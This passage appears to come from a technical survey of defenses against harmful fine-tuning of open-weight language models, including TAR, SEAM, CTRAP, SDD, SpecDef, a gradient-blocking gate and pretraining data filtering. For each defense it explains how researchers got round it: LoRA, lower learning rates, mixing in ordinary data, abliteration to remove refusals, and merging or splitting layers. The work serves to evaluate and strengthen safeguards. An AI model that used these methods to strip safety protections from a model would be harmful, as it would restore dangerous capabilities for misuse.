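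Both accounts can be true, since unstable first steps could derail the attack and leave the model with maximum-entropy output. All six simulated attackers in the biosecurity training updated every weight and began at their full learning rate. Training could therefore reduce its loss by finding weights that made such attacks unstable, and the loss did not penalize weights from which an attacker who started more slowly could still succeed. Adversarial training for images has the same weakness when its inner attack is too easy to obstruct, as its combination with thermometer encoding showed.

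### Comparison with exploding gradients in image defenses

TAR adds no computation to the model, unlike Defense-GAN, which obstructed attackers with a long computation between the input image and its classification. The released model is an ordinary Llama-3 with different weights. An attacker can compute its gradients accurately, but they seem to be a reliable guide only for small changes to the weights. This makes TAR closer to k-winners-take-all, whose gradients were also reliable only for tiny changes to the input, or to the ensemble defense that lost half its reported robustness when the attacker changed the step size.

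A failed attack on TAR leaves the attacker with a broken model, whereas a failed attack on an image classifier leaves a picture that is still labeled correctly. The broken model could easily be mistaken for evidence that the knowledge is gone, but the attacker still has the original file and can start again with other settings.

By the definitions in the first section, TAR was not robust even at a budget of 500 steps, because LoRA broke it within that limit. TAR is a better example of gradient masking than RepNoise, because a standard attack on TAR could fail for hundreds of steps while a gentler one that used about as much compute succeeded. RepNoise failed as soon as the attacker used a standard training program. TAR's masking was imperfect, since some of the standard 1,000-step attacks also succeeded when repeated.

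### What TAR achieved

TAR does make some attacks harder, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge. Against LLMU, one of the older unlearning methods in the comparison, an attacker's loss fell in under 20 steps to the level associated with recovered knowledge. Against TAR, 18 of the 26 attackers ended at 30% accuracy or below after 500 steps. Someone who fine-tunes with default settings and gives up after one failure would not get the knowledge back. An experienced attacker would probably try a lower learning rate or LoRA within a few runs, so TAR adds little work for them.

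Honest users can still fine-tune the model to some extent. Training on economics texts improved accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This test used a low learning rate, so it does not show how well ordinary fine-tuning works at higher ones. Tamirisa and colleagues also warn that users have to keep hazardous material out of their data, because fine-tuning on a contaminated dataset could leave them with a poor model.

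Tamirisa and colleagues present their results as evidence that progress on tamper resistance is possible, but they say that such safeguards "can eventually be circumvented". They also found that lengthening TAR's simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps kept the real attacker's loss high for longer. After an early version of TAR failed against attackers who mixed harmless and hazardous text, they added a simulated attacker that did the same. Accuracy after those attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attackers fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

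They expect that similar patches could easily fix the weakness to LoRA and unfamiliar learning rates. This is plausible for any one attack, and the improved overall average suggests that a patch can help against attacks it did not include. But the developer has to choose the simulated attackers before release, and each addition increases the compute needed for training. An attacker can then study the finished model and look for whatever the developer left out. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) re-examined TAR, together with SEAM, a defense designed to make harmful fine-tuning backfire.

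## Self-destructing models

TAR tries to stop harmful fine-tuning from working. A self-destructing model instead lets the attacker's loss go down, but it is supposed to lose its general abilities in the process and become useless.

The name comes from *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), although that paper had a different aim. Henderson and colleagues wanted to make a pretrained model no better a starting point for a chosen harmful task than an untrained network. They measured the attacker's advantage as

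$$\mathcal{E}_n = \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta_r, D_n)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the released model, $\theta_r$ is a network with random weights, $D_n$ is a set of $n$ training examples, and $M$ is performance on the harmful task. The attacker picks the best fine-tuning procedure $f$ in each case. If $\mathcal{E}_n$ is zero or less, the released model gives the attacker no advantage over starting from random weights.

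Henderson and colleagues' method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks, as TAR later did, but simply maximizes the attacker's loss. They tested it on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies with the pronouns changed to "they". They wanted the model to remain good at identifying a person's profession but be hard to fine-tune to identify their gender.

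A high loss can be misleading when a task has only two possible answers. A model that always predicts the wrong gender has a high loss, but an attacker can fix it by swapping the labels. The simulated attacker could therefore also recalibrate the model's outputs. After MLAC, the model learned the blocked task about as badly as a randomly initialized network, even when the attacker tried 50 combinations of settings. The test was fairly demanding, but it used a tiny model and a simple task.

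### Opposed gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduced SEAM, which is meant to cause an actual collapse. It computes one gradient on harmful examples, $g_h$, and another on ordinary ones, $g_b$, and trains the model to push their cosine similarity towards $-1$, where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If an attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ against the harmful gradient, the loss on ordinary text changes by about

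$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b$$

This is positive when the gradients are opposed, so a step that improves the model's harmful answers makes its ordinary ones worse.

A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, can illustrate the trap. Suppose the harmful loss is $(x-3)^2/2$, the ordinary loss is $(x-y)^2/2$, and the developer releases the model at $x=0.1$, $y=0$. On a graph, harmful training moves the model straight to the right, and ordinary training moves it up and to the left. These directions are 135 degrees apart, so their cosine is $-0.71$. An attacker who trains only on harmful data moves the model right until $x=3$, which reduces the harmful loss to zero but raises the ordinary loss from 0.005 to 4.5.

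SEAM has two more loss terms. One raises the loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. The other trains the model to refuse. Differentiating the cosine exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so Wang and colleagues estimate the result by recomputing each gradient at slightly shifted weights.

Llama-2-7B was attacked with 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates. The table gives averages over 20 runs. Harmfulness is a classifier's score from 0 to 100. Ability is average accuracy on four general benchmarks, and it was about 51% before the attack.

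| Learning rate, relative to the lowest | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3 | 51.7% | 2.6 | 47.9% |
| 2.5 | 77.5 | 50.6% | 3.1 | 42.7% |
| 4 | 80.4 | 49.7% | 5.5 | 39.3% |
| 5 | 78.8 | 49.8% | 0.2 | 25.8% |
| 10 | 79.5 | 50.2% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

At the two highest rates, the model scored close to chance on the benchmarks. One sample answer was a long string of words like "the" and "to". At a lower rate, the model still refused harmful requests in fluent sentences, so part of SEAM's protection comes from ordinary resistance before any collapse. When Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term, the attacks left the model's abilities largely intact, which is good evidence that this term causes the collapse.

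SEAM also did better than TAR against two simple changes to the attack. It kept harmfulness below 10 when the attacker trained LoRA add-ons, and when the attacker used very small steps, the model had still collapsed after 50,000 of them. Wang and colleagues could not repair a collapsed model with 50 times the compute of the original attack. This result matters less, since an attacker can go back to the downloaded file.

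### Collapse on cue and irrelevant answers

*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to be useless at the weights where that step lands:

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary safety training at the released weights $\theta$. The second is low if, after a harmful step of size $\alpha$, the model predicts the same fixed word whatever the conversation. In the paper's example, a harmfully fine-tuned model answered a question by repeating "error" over and over.

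Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on 500 harmful examples. A classifier then labeled 65.5% of its answers harmful when the model had only ordinary safety training, 11.3% when it had CTRAP, and 58% to 67% when it had one of four other defenses. Models with CTRAP learned harmless tasks about as well as models without it.

The protection depended on the size of the simulated step. With $\alpha=0.1$, a small attack produced harmful answers 2.2% of the time. This rose to 12.2% when $\alpha$ was ten times smaller and to 10.5% when it was ten times larger. Yi and colleagues suggest that a step of the wrong size simulates real attacks badly. They designed CTRAP for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, where the attacker supplies examples and the company controls the training. Someone who has the weights can control the training too, including its step size.

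In *SDD*, short for Self-Degraded Defense, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) paired about 8,000 harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions, so a request for help with a killing might get instructions for making coffee. They discarded pairs that a similarity check found too closely related, then fine-tuned the model on the rest, without a simulated attack or special loss. Harmful fine-tuning has to make those good answers less likely, and they argue that this damages the model's ability to give good answers in general.

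The argument has a gap because harmful fine-tuning lowers the probability of coffee instructions after a question about killing, but doesn't directly train the model against giving them after a question about coffee. The theorem in the paper shows only that general ability can fall under some conditions, so experiments are needed to tell whether it falls in a real model.

In the experiments, SDD's MMLU score fell from 47.0% to 29.3% after fine-tuning on harmful examples, not far above guessing. But the main results give no MMLU score for an undefended model after the same attack, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from SDD. After training on 100 harmful examples, 80% of the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to harmful requests got the highest harmfulness rating, compared with none of SDD's. This measure excludes answers with the second-highest rating, and Chen and colleagues note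 that a rate of zero does not mean the model gave no harmful answers.

### What holds the trap in place

The developer made the gradients oppose each other at one setting of the weights. Once an attacker takes a training step after release, the gradients change, and the attacker's loss has no term that keeps them opposed. Wang and colleagues plot opposed gradients in individual layers, but only at the released weights. In their attacks, the damage does build up over hundreds of steps, so the effect extends some distance from those weights, but most of those attacks followed the harmful gradient alone.

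The two-weight model shows what can happen when the attacker also trains on ordinary data. Minimizing the sum of the two losses first increases $x$, which raises the ordinary loss. The ordinary gradient then increases $y$ as well, and the model converges to $x=3$, $y=3$, where both losses are zero. The gradients were opposed at the start because increasing $x$ without changing $y$ raised the ordinary loss.

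A developer can make this escape slower. If the ordinary loss is $(x - y/10)^2/2$, the cosine at the release point is $-0.995$, almost a perfect trap, and the shared solution moves out to $y=30$. It still exists, but plain gradient descent takes much longer to reach it. Weights that are both capable and compliant must also exist for a real model, because harmful fine-tuning of the undefended version finds them. It is harder to say how much work it takes to reach them from the defended weights.

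Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) report in *One Step to the Side* that a simple change to harmful fine-tuning, adding a loss on ordinary examples, defeated every defense they tested, including CTRAP and SDD. They did not test SEAM.

The evidence on SEAM conflicts. Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into ordinary data. At the highest proportion, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6, while SEAM's rose only to 9.5. SEAM's ability stayed at 50.8%, so the model had not self-destructed and something else was protecting it, perhaps the term that raises the loss on harmful answers. When they added a loss on ordinary data with a weight of up to 0.2, SEAM's harmfulness score still stayed below 10.

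Kuo, Smith and Yadav got nearly the opposite result in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of 10% harmful examples and 90% movie reviews. The attack success rate was 73.4% with SEAM and 76.6% without a defense. They did not measure general ability afterwards, but a collapsed model would be unlikely to produce so many answers that a classifier judged harmful.

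Several differences could explain the disagreement. Kuo and colleagues trained their own version of SEAM on a newer model, with different safety data, and their attack went through its examples 20 times. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time. Mixed data may not always defeat SEAM, but SEAM clearly doesn't resist it in every setting.

Whether a self-destructing model's gradient counts as masked depends on what the attacker is optimizing for. As Zloczower and colleagues point out, these defenses don't hide the harmful gradient, which leads to weights with a low harmful loss. But the attacker also needs a working model, and the loss doesn't include that requirement. Several of the image evaluations had the same kind of mismatch between the loss and the attacker's goal.

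CTRAP and SDD look masked by the definition in the first section. The usual search ends in a broken model, but when the loss includes everything the attacker wants, the gradients are informative and the search finds a usable model. This is a milder problem for an evaluator than a shattered gradient, because adding ordinary examples to the training data fixes it.

### Attacks that skip the training

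An attacker can also skip harmful training. Kuo and colleagues used abliteration, which edits the weights directly to remove refusals. It raised the attack success rate on BeaverTails from 2% to 73% on a SEAM-protected Llama-3.1-8B, and from 13% to 85% on the model without SEAM.

A request counted toward the 73% if any of 96 variants of the edit worked on it. A single variant, chosen beforehand using separate requests, still succeeded on 58%. A preselected edit lowered the SEAM model's MMLU score only from 63.0% to 61.5%, so the model did not self-destruct. Wang and colleagues report a similar result in their own appendix, where this kind of edit succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model.

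TAR held up better on BeaverTails, where the edit raised attack success from 5% to 26%. It is hard to say more because the paper's results for TAR are inconsistent elsewhere. On HarmBench, one table gives 33% for the full set of edits and another gives 77%. The TAR model had also lost much of its general ability before the edit, scoring 47.4% on MMLU compared with 68.0% for the undefended model.

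*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), an ICML workshop study, tested two kinds of tampering that require no training on three open-weight models, including a self-destructing Llama-3.2-1B. One combined malicious standing instructions with a prewritten start to the model's answer, and the other removed refusals from the model's internal representations. The study found substantial increases in harmful responses and recommends testing prompts, representations and weights before release.

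These results resemble masking. In image research, a gradient-free attack that beat a gradient attack was a warning sign, because both attacks searched the same set of slightly altered pictures for the same kind of error. The gradient attack had more information, so if it did worse, its gradients were probably misleading it.

Abliteration and fine-tuning can both change a model's weights, but fine-tuning trains the model on harmful answers, while abliteration removes a refusal mechanism that SEAM was not designed to protect. Writing the start of the model's answer for it changes no weights.

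Kuo and colleagues' results also include a useful control, from a separate comparison with a different classifier. On an undefended Llama-3.1-8B, the edit succeeded 99% of the time and fine-tuning succeeded 76.6% of the time. Nobody had altered that model's gradients, and the edit had the advantage of many attempts per request, so it would be strange to treat the gap as a sign of gradient masking. SEAM's figures in the same comparison were 98% and 73.4%, almost the same gap. The edit is stronger evidence that SEAM's threat model was too narrow. Training on harmful examples triggers the trap, but an attacker who wants answers the model already knows may not need such examples.

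Developers can also train against the edit. Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies the edit to a copy of the model during training and adjusts the original weights so that the edited copy is less likely to give harmful answers. They report a gain of 10 to 20 percentage points across the training-free attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding ART reduced the edit's success rate from 98% to 78% for SEAM and from 83% to 67% for TAR. Wang and colleagues reduced it further for SEAM, from 98% to 36%, by fine-tuning on 500 more varied refusals.

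ART alone raised a small Gemma model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 11%. It also gave no protection against the mixed-data fine-tuning attack, which succeeded 76.8% of the time on a Llama model with ART alone.

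## Spectral deformation and the limits of slowing an attacker's training

TAR and the self-destructing models get their resistance from a training process whose effects are hard to predict. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took a more mathematical approach. They study how to resist fine-tuning by making gradient-based training slow or unstable, which they call convergence-rate control. Their defense, SpecDef (spectral deformation), rewrites some of a model's weight matrices without changing its answers, much as the developer in the one-weight model published $u$ instead of $w$. They also prove a limit on defenses of this kind, including their own.

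### Curvature and step size

Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as a weight moves. Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss diverges when the step size exceeds $2/L$, where $L$ is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. In the one-weight model, publishing $u$ raised the curvature from 1 to 10,000, which lowered the step size above which training diverges from 2 to 0.0002.

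High curvature alone doesn't slow an attacker down. In the one-weight model, the steeper slope made up for the smaller step size. The trouble starts when one step size has to suit several directions. Suppose there are two weights and the developer has stretched only the first:

$$L(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{2}(100u-3)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(v-3)^2$$

A step size of 0.0001 takes $u$ to its target in one step. But $v$ covers a ten-thousandth of its remaining distance at each step, so it needs about 6,900 steps to halve that distance. The attacker can't speed this up much, because $u$ diverges at step sizes above 0.0002, and even at that limit $v$ would need almost 3,500 steps.

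Giving each weight its own step size would solve the problem in this example, because the stretched direction coincides with a single weight. Common optimizers such as Adam do roughly this. If the developer instead published two numbers that were equal mixtures of $u$ and $v$, each would have a curvature of about 5,000, and an optimizer that sets a separate step size for each would treat them alike. The stretched directions in a real weight matrix are likewise mixtures of thousands of weights.

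Rosati and colleagues base their argument on standard results in which the number of training steps grows with the square of $L$ for ordinary gradient descent and with the square root of $L$ for the best method that uses only gradients. These results describe worst cases, so they don't prove that every attack on a high-curvature model is slow.

### Stretching a matrix without changing the model

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. The singular value decomposition, $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, describes this as taking a set of perpendicular directions, stretching each by its own factor, and rotating the result. The stretching factors are the singular values, listed in $\Sigma$. SpecDef multiplies the largest $k$ of them by a number $\alpha$ and inserts a second matrix that divides by $\alpha$ again:

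$$W = \underbrace{\big(U\,T^{-1}\,U^\top\big)}_{\text{compensating layer}}\ \underbrace{\big(U\,T\,\Sigma\,V^\top\big)}_{\text{stretched layer}}$$

Here $T$ is a diagonal matrix whose first $k$ diagonal entries are $\alpha$ and the rest are 1. The two layers together compute the same output as $W$, apart from rounding. In most of the language-model tests, Rosati and colleagues stretched 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen matrices. The procedure requires no training and takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models.

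With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, the compensating layer receives some inputs 10,000 times larger than usual, so a tiny change to its weights can have 10,000 times the usual effect on its output. This sensitivity causes the high curvature. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on a network's largest curvature that rises with the largest singular value of a weight matrix. The bound is weak when that matrix's directions line up badly with those of the neighboring layers. In their experiments, SpecDef worked best on the matrices that produce the output of the attention layers.

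Since each pair of layers computes what the original matrix did, the loss depends on all the other weights exactly as before, with the same curvature. In exact arithmetic, an attacker who froze the five pairs and trained everything else would be fine-tuning the original model with five of its matrices held fixed. Rosati and colleagues mention trying quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) and simple rescaling, both of which made the model numerically unstable, but they don't mention freezing. They do acknowledge that an attacker could more easily multiply each pair of layers together to recover $W$. This takes seconds and removes the defense completely. They made no attempt to hide the added layers.

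### What happened to the attacks

The first tests used a version of Llama-3.1-8B in which an unlearning method called ELM had already suppressed biology knowledge. Without SpecDef, a relearning attack brought the model to 60% accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions in 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at $\alpha = 10{,}000$, the runs at all five learning rates diverged within about 20 steps, and accuracy stayed near 20%. Rosati and colleagues counted a run as diverged once the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, had doubled. They stopped each run at that point, so the tests can't show whether the models would have recovered with more training.

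Harmful fine-tuning took more stretching to stop. At $\alpha = 10{,}000$, for four of the five learning rates, at least one of the three runs did not diverge. At $\alpha = 1{,}000{,}000$, every run diverged. On GPT-OSS-20B, an attacker using LoRA needed between 193 and 580 steps to make over 60% of the answers harmful, but with $\alpha = 10{,}000$ every run diverged by step 10.

Too little stretching can help the attacker. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$ and the lowest learning rate, the attack on GPT-OSS-20B reached an average harmfulness of 67% in 16 steps instead of 580, although at least one run diverged. Part of that score may come from gibberish, which the classifier sometimes labels as harmful. But Rosati and colleagues expected a speed-up, because moderate stretching makes each update more powerful without making it unstable.

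Even at $\alpha$ of one billion, SpecDef changed the model's scores on general benchmarks by at most one point. But it obstructs harmless fine-tuning as much as harmful fine-tuning, which for many users would remove a main reason to choose an open-weight model. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, described SpecDef as a global lock on training for any task.

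Rosati and colleagues also tried three optimizers that account for curvature. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate it separately for each weight, and Muon evens out the update across all the directions of a matrix. Sophia failed in every run at $\alpha = 1{,}000$, and AdaHessian failed in most. Muon still worked at that level of stretching and, at its highest learning rate, reached 62% on the biosecurity questions in an average of 140 steps, compared with 316 steps on the model without SpecDef. Muon diverged in every run at $\alpha = 100{,}000$.

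To find out why, they computed every curvature term in a very small network. The largest terms were for interactions between different weights, which are left out by methods that treat each weight separately, as in the example with mixtures of $u$ and $v$. They also tested Newton's method, which uses all the terms, but its accuracy was little better than chance even before the stretching (62.5% before and 62.1% after), so that comparison can't be used to judge SpecDef.

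An experiment with an image generator, in the appendix, raises a more serious doubt, which is that an attacker may be able to get past the defense by lowering the learning rate. Researchers had removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion, and the attack used LoRA to teach it again. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, the defense held at the usual learning rate, but at a rate 100 times lower, the attacked model came about as close to Van Gogh's style as an undefended model did after the same attack. With $\alpha = 100{,}000$, this happened at a rate 1,000 times lower than usual. With $\alpha$ at one million, the defense held at every rate tested, but the pattern suggests that cutting the rate another tenfold would break it.

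These results would make sense if changing the stretched weights alone was enough for the attack. In the two-weight example, an attacker who only needs to move $u$ can use a tiny step size and ignore $v$. The tests on Llama could have missed this because they stopped at the learning rate below which the undefended model no longer learned, and a model in which some weights have 10,000 times their usual effect might still learn at lower rates.

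### The two theorems

The first theorem concerns how a developer could raise a network's largest curvature without limit while keeping its outputs practically the same. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between layers, don't amplify differences much and have bounded first and second derivatives. The inputs and activation functions can then contribute only a limited amount of curvature, so an unlimited increase has to come from the weight matrices. Rosati and colleagues argue that most modern networks come close enough to meeting these assumptions.

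The second theorem gives the attacker a way to respond. Suppose a network has $n$ weight matrices and the largest singular value in any of them is $M$. By adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers, the attacker can reduce that maximum to $M^{1/k}$ and leave the network's outputs unchanged. The method is to split each matrix into $k$ factors. For a square matrix and $k=4$:

$$W = \big(U\Sigma^{1/4}U^\top\big)\big(U\Sigma^{1/4}U^\top\big)\big(U\Sigma^{1/4}U^\top\big)\big(U\Sigma^{1/4}V^\top\big)$$

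If $M$ is 10,000, no factor has a singular value above 10. The defender can freely multiply $M$ by another 10,000, but the attacker then needs only four more factors per matrix to bring the largest singular value back down to 10. The number of added layers grows logarithmically with $M$.

Smaller singular values don't guarantee that training will work, because the factors still multiply together. Rosati and colleagues tested the attack on Llama-3.1-8B with one matrix stretched by a factor of $\alpha$. One added layer was enough to restore training at $\alpha = 10^5$, two at $10^6$ and three at $10^9$, and the model reached 60% or more on the biosecurity questions within 130 steps. With one layer fewer, the attack diverged each time. These results are consistent with a single threshold for the stretch per factor, calculated by taking the root of $\alpha$ that matches the number of factors.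 Training worked when this value was about 320 or less and failed when it was about 1,000 or more.

Stretching every layer makes the attack require more resources, because moderate singular values compound from one layer to the next. On SmolLM2, which has 360 million parameters, SpecDef alone increased the count to 876 million, and undoing it at $\alpha$ of ten million took 4.99 billion. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Rosati and colleagues accept that such increases deter only attackers with little skill or money. They recommend SpecDef for preventing accidents, such as a user weakening a model's refusals by mistake, and not for stopping determined attackers.

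Their figures also overstate how hard it would be to defeat SpecDef as released. The attacker doesn't need the larger network, because multiplying each pair of layers back together makes the model smaller. The theorem matters more for a hypothetical version that hid its compensating layers too well for anyone to find and merge them.

Both attacks are changes of variables, like the one Athalye and colleagues used against an idealized Defense-GAN. Their attack limited the attacker to images the generator could produce. Merging or splitting a square matrix imposes no such limit, because the new variables can express every matrix the old ones could.

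### Does the limit cover earlier defenses?

Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with nine earlier methods by running the same relearning attack at five learning rates. The table shows three of the rates and most of the methods. Each entry is the number of steps the attack took to reach 60% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, averaged over three runs of at most 510 steps.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Lowest learning rate | 5 times higher | 30 times higher |
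|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 20 |
| Representation rerouting | 25.1% | 300 | 33 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached (55.8%) | 40 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not reached (46.8%) | 40 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | Not reached (50.6%) | 66 | 46 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached (30.7%) | 126 | 66 |
| ELM with SpecDef | 20.4% | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |

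At the lowest rate, seven of the nine earlier methods kept the model below 60% for all 510 steps, and TAR looked almost perfect. At the highest rate, all nine failed within 20 to 66 steps. An evaluator who tested only the lowest rate would have reported strong resistance, but raising the rate fivefold removes most of it. The comparison also included a model pretrained on filtered data, which resisted the training for longer.

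This attack did more than recover suppressed knowledge, because its 60% target was above the undefended model's starting score. It trained on 1,020 of the benchmark's own questions and tested on 255 others. TAR's developers had measured about 70% for a closely related model, so the low starting score here may partly reflect the question format, and some of the improvement may come from learning that format. The step counts are still useful for comparison. At the four higher learning rates, the attack took three to seven times as many steps on the TAR-defended model as on the undefended one.

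Rosati and colleagues say in the main text that their theorems apply to any open-weight defense that works by making harmful training take longer, but their appendix contradicts this. They measured the weight matrices of the earlier defended models and found singular values similar to ordinary Llama's, with none above about 15. Splitting those matrices would achieve little because there are no inflated values to reduce. They say in the appendix that their framework does not rule these methods out as a class.

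The proof is also narrower than the claim in three ways. It covers changes that leave the model's outputs nearly the same, whereas TAR and RepNoise deliberately change what the model does with hazardous text. It concerns unlimited increases in curvature, but a defender only has to exceed the attacker's budget, so a large finite slowdown might be enough. And training time depends on more than curvature, including the distance between the released weights and the attacker's target. Rosati and colleagues set this distance aside because pretrained models usually start close to the tasks they are fine-tuned for. That is reasonable when a model has learned the material and a defense has suppressed it, but a model that never learned it may have further to go, and splitting its matrices wouldn't shorten the distance.

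So the theorems clearly cover SpecDef and other methods that work by inflating singular values. It's less clear whether they cover TAR. Its exploding gradients suggest sharp curvature near the released weights, and normal singular values don't rule that out, since curvature also depends on the data and on how the layers line up. If so, TAR slows training through a form of curvature that the layer-splitting attack doesn't address.

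Rosati and colleagues suggest that the earlier defenses work by making the loss unusually flat in the directions the attacker needs. To test this, they used SpecDef as an attack, with a mild $\alpha$ of 10 on 20 layers. RMU had resisted the relearning attack for 510 steps, but with this change the attack reached 60% in 23. TAR's average rose from 30% to 51%, with at least one run diverging. The same change also sped up the attack on undefended Llama, from 100 steps to 20, and raising the learning rate had a similar effect on the defended models, so the result fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others. Larger batches, which average out randomness in the gradients, made little difference for most methods, so that randomness probably doesn't explain the defenses' resistance.

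A defense could also make each training step require more resources instead of increasing the number of steps. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues propose a lock in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* that reportedly increases the memory needed for fine-tuning. If it works that way, these theorems don't cover it either.

### A gate that discards gradients

The Unidirectional Safety Gate doesn't slow harmful training but blocks its gradients outright. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, insert two fixed operations after the last transformer layer, near the model's output. If $h$ is the activation for one token, written as a row of numbers, the first operation multiplies it by a single number and the second reverses this:

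$$y = (h\,W h^\top)\,h, \qquad h = y\,\big(y\,W y^\top\big)^{-1/3}$$

They choose the matrix $W$ so that $hW$ is close to zero for activations $h$ from harmful examples. Every term in the gradient of the first operation contains $hW$ or its equivalent, so the gradient for those examples is also close to zero. In practice, the software also computes the size of $hW$ relative to $h$ and sets the gradient to zero if the ratio is below a threshold.

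The two operations together return exactly the $h$ they started with, so the correct gradient for the pair is the gradient of a layer that does nothing. The first operation's tiny slopes cancel the second's huge ones. Harmful gradients disappear only because the explicit rule overwrites the correct value. This is a very clear case of obfuscated gradients, and the substitute backward pass from 2018 would defeat it. Treating the operations as if they did nothing would be exact here, whereas it was only an approximation for the cleaning step in image defenses.

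Huang and colleagues report that harmful fine-tuning raised the attack success rate on an undefended Llama-3.1-8B from 1% to 74% on one set of requests and from 3.5% to 78% on another. With the gate, fine-tuning did not change the rate for any of the two models and three datasets tested. But the attack trained only layers that come before the gate, and Huang and colleagues had set the threshold to block every harmful example in their reference set, which covered the attacker's data. No gradient reached the layers being trained, so the model could not learn from that data. The results confirm that the gate was active, but they don't test how hard it is to bypass.

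The gate also blocks some safe training examples. It let through every safe example in four of the six settings, but only 79% and 69% of them in the two that used BeaverTails, where safe and harmful examples are harder to tell apart.

Rosati and colleagues' theorems do not apply to this design, because the gate leaves the model's weight matrices and true curvature unchanged. The relevant attack is simple removal, since deleting both operations restores the original model exactly. An attacker who runs their own training software could also leave the operations in place and ignore the rule. Huang and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model. They assume a "partially protected" release, in which the developer has secured the gate, for instance by encrypting it or merging it with neighboring layers, but they have made only a preliminary attempt at merging. That assumption leaves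 out the main difficulty of protecting an ordinary open-weight release.

The gate may fail even if the attacker never modifies it. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues continued training a defended model on harmless data unlike the data they had used to set the threshold. At low and moderate learning rates, the gate still blocked every harmful example. At a high rate, the model's activations shifted so much that the gate blocked none. Under their threat model, the attacker chooses both the data and the training settings, so an attacker could do this first and then fine-tune on harmful examples, though they did not test that second step.

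## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data

The defenses discussed so far all start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Data filtering removes that material from the pretraining text, so the model never learns it. This makes filtering the strongest candidate for a defense that doesn't depend on gradient masking. Even with accurate gradients, an attacker may gain little, because the weights don't contain the material.

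Training on the unfiltered text would have produced weights that contain the filtered knowledge, so such weights exist, but an attacker needs information to find them. Suppose a missing fact is one choice out of 1,000, and nothing in the training data makes any option more likely than the others. The model then has a 0.1% chance of guessing right, and changing the step size or optimizer doesn't improve those odds. The attacker has to supply the answer, either as new training data or in the prompt.

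Real knowledge is less isolated than this. Filters miss some documents, and a capable model may be able to use related science to work out part of what is missing.

### Same behavior, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that distinguishes hidden knowledge from absent knowledge. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. As a control, they trained a third, randomly initialized network to copy the same outputs.

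All three models were now about equally bad at Korean. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each one on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model recovered quickly, while the other two learned much more slowly and at about the same speed as each other. They found this at every learning rate they tried, and saw the same pattern with arithmetic, where the missing skills were multiplication and division.

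No test of the models' outputs before the attack could have revealed this difference. An unlearning method can therefore make a model behave as if it had never seen the material while leaving the material in the weights. The two slower models had no special defense and were slow because they had to learn Korean from the beginning.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public test of data filtering as a defense against tampering. They tried to keep a model from learning the kind of biology that WMDP's biosecurity questions cover.

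The filter in *Deep Ignorance* has two stages. The first uses a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on these topics, according to EleutherAI's summary of the paper. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, stay in the training data without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, then selects which of the rest to remove. Screening the whole collection took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

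O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in a final stage with more instructional and specialized text. Their "strong" filter skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more blocked terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage and 9.36% from the final stage. The "weak" filter uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

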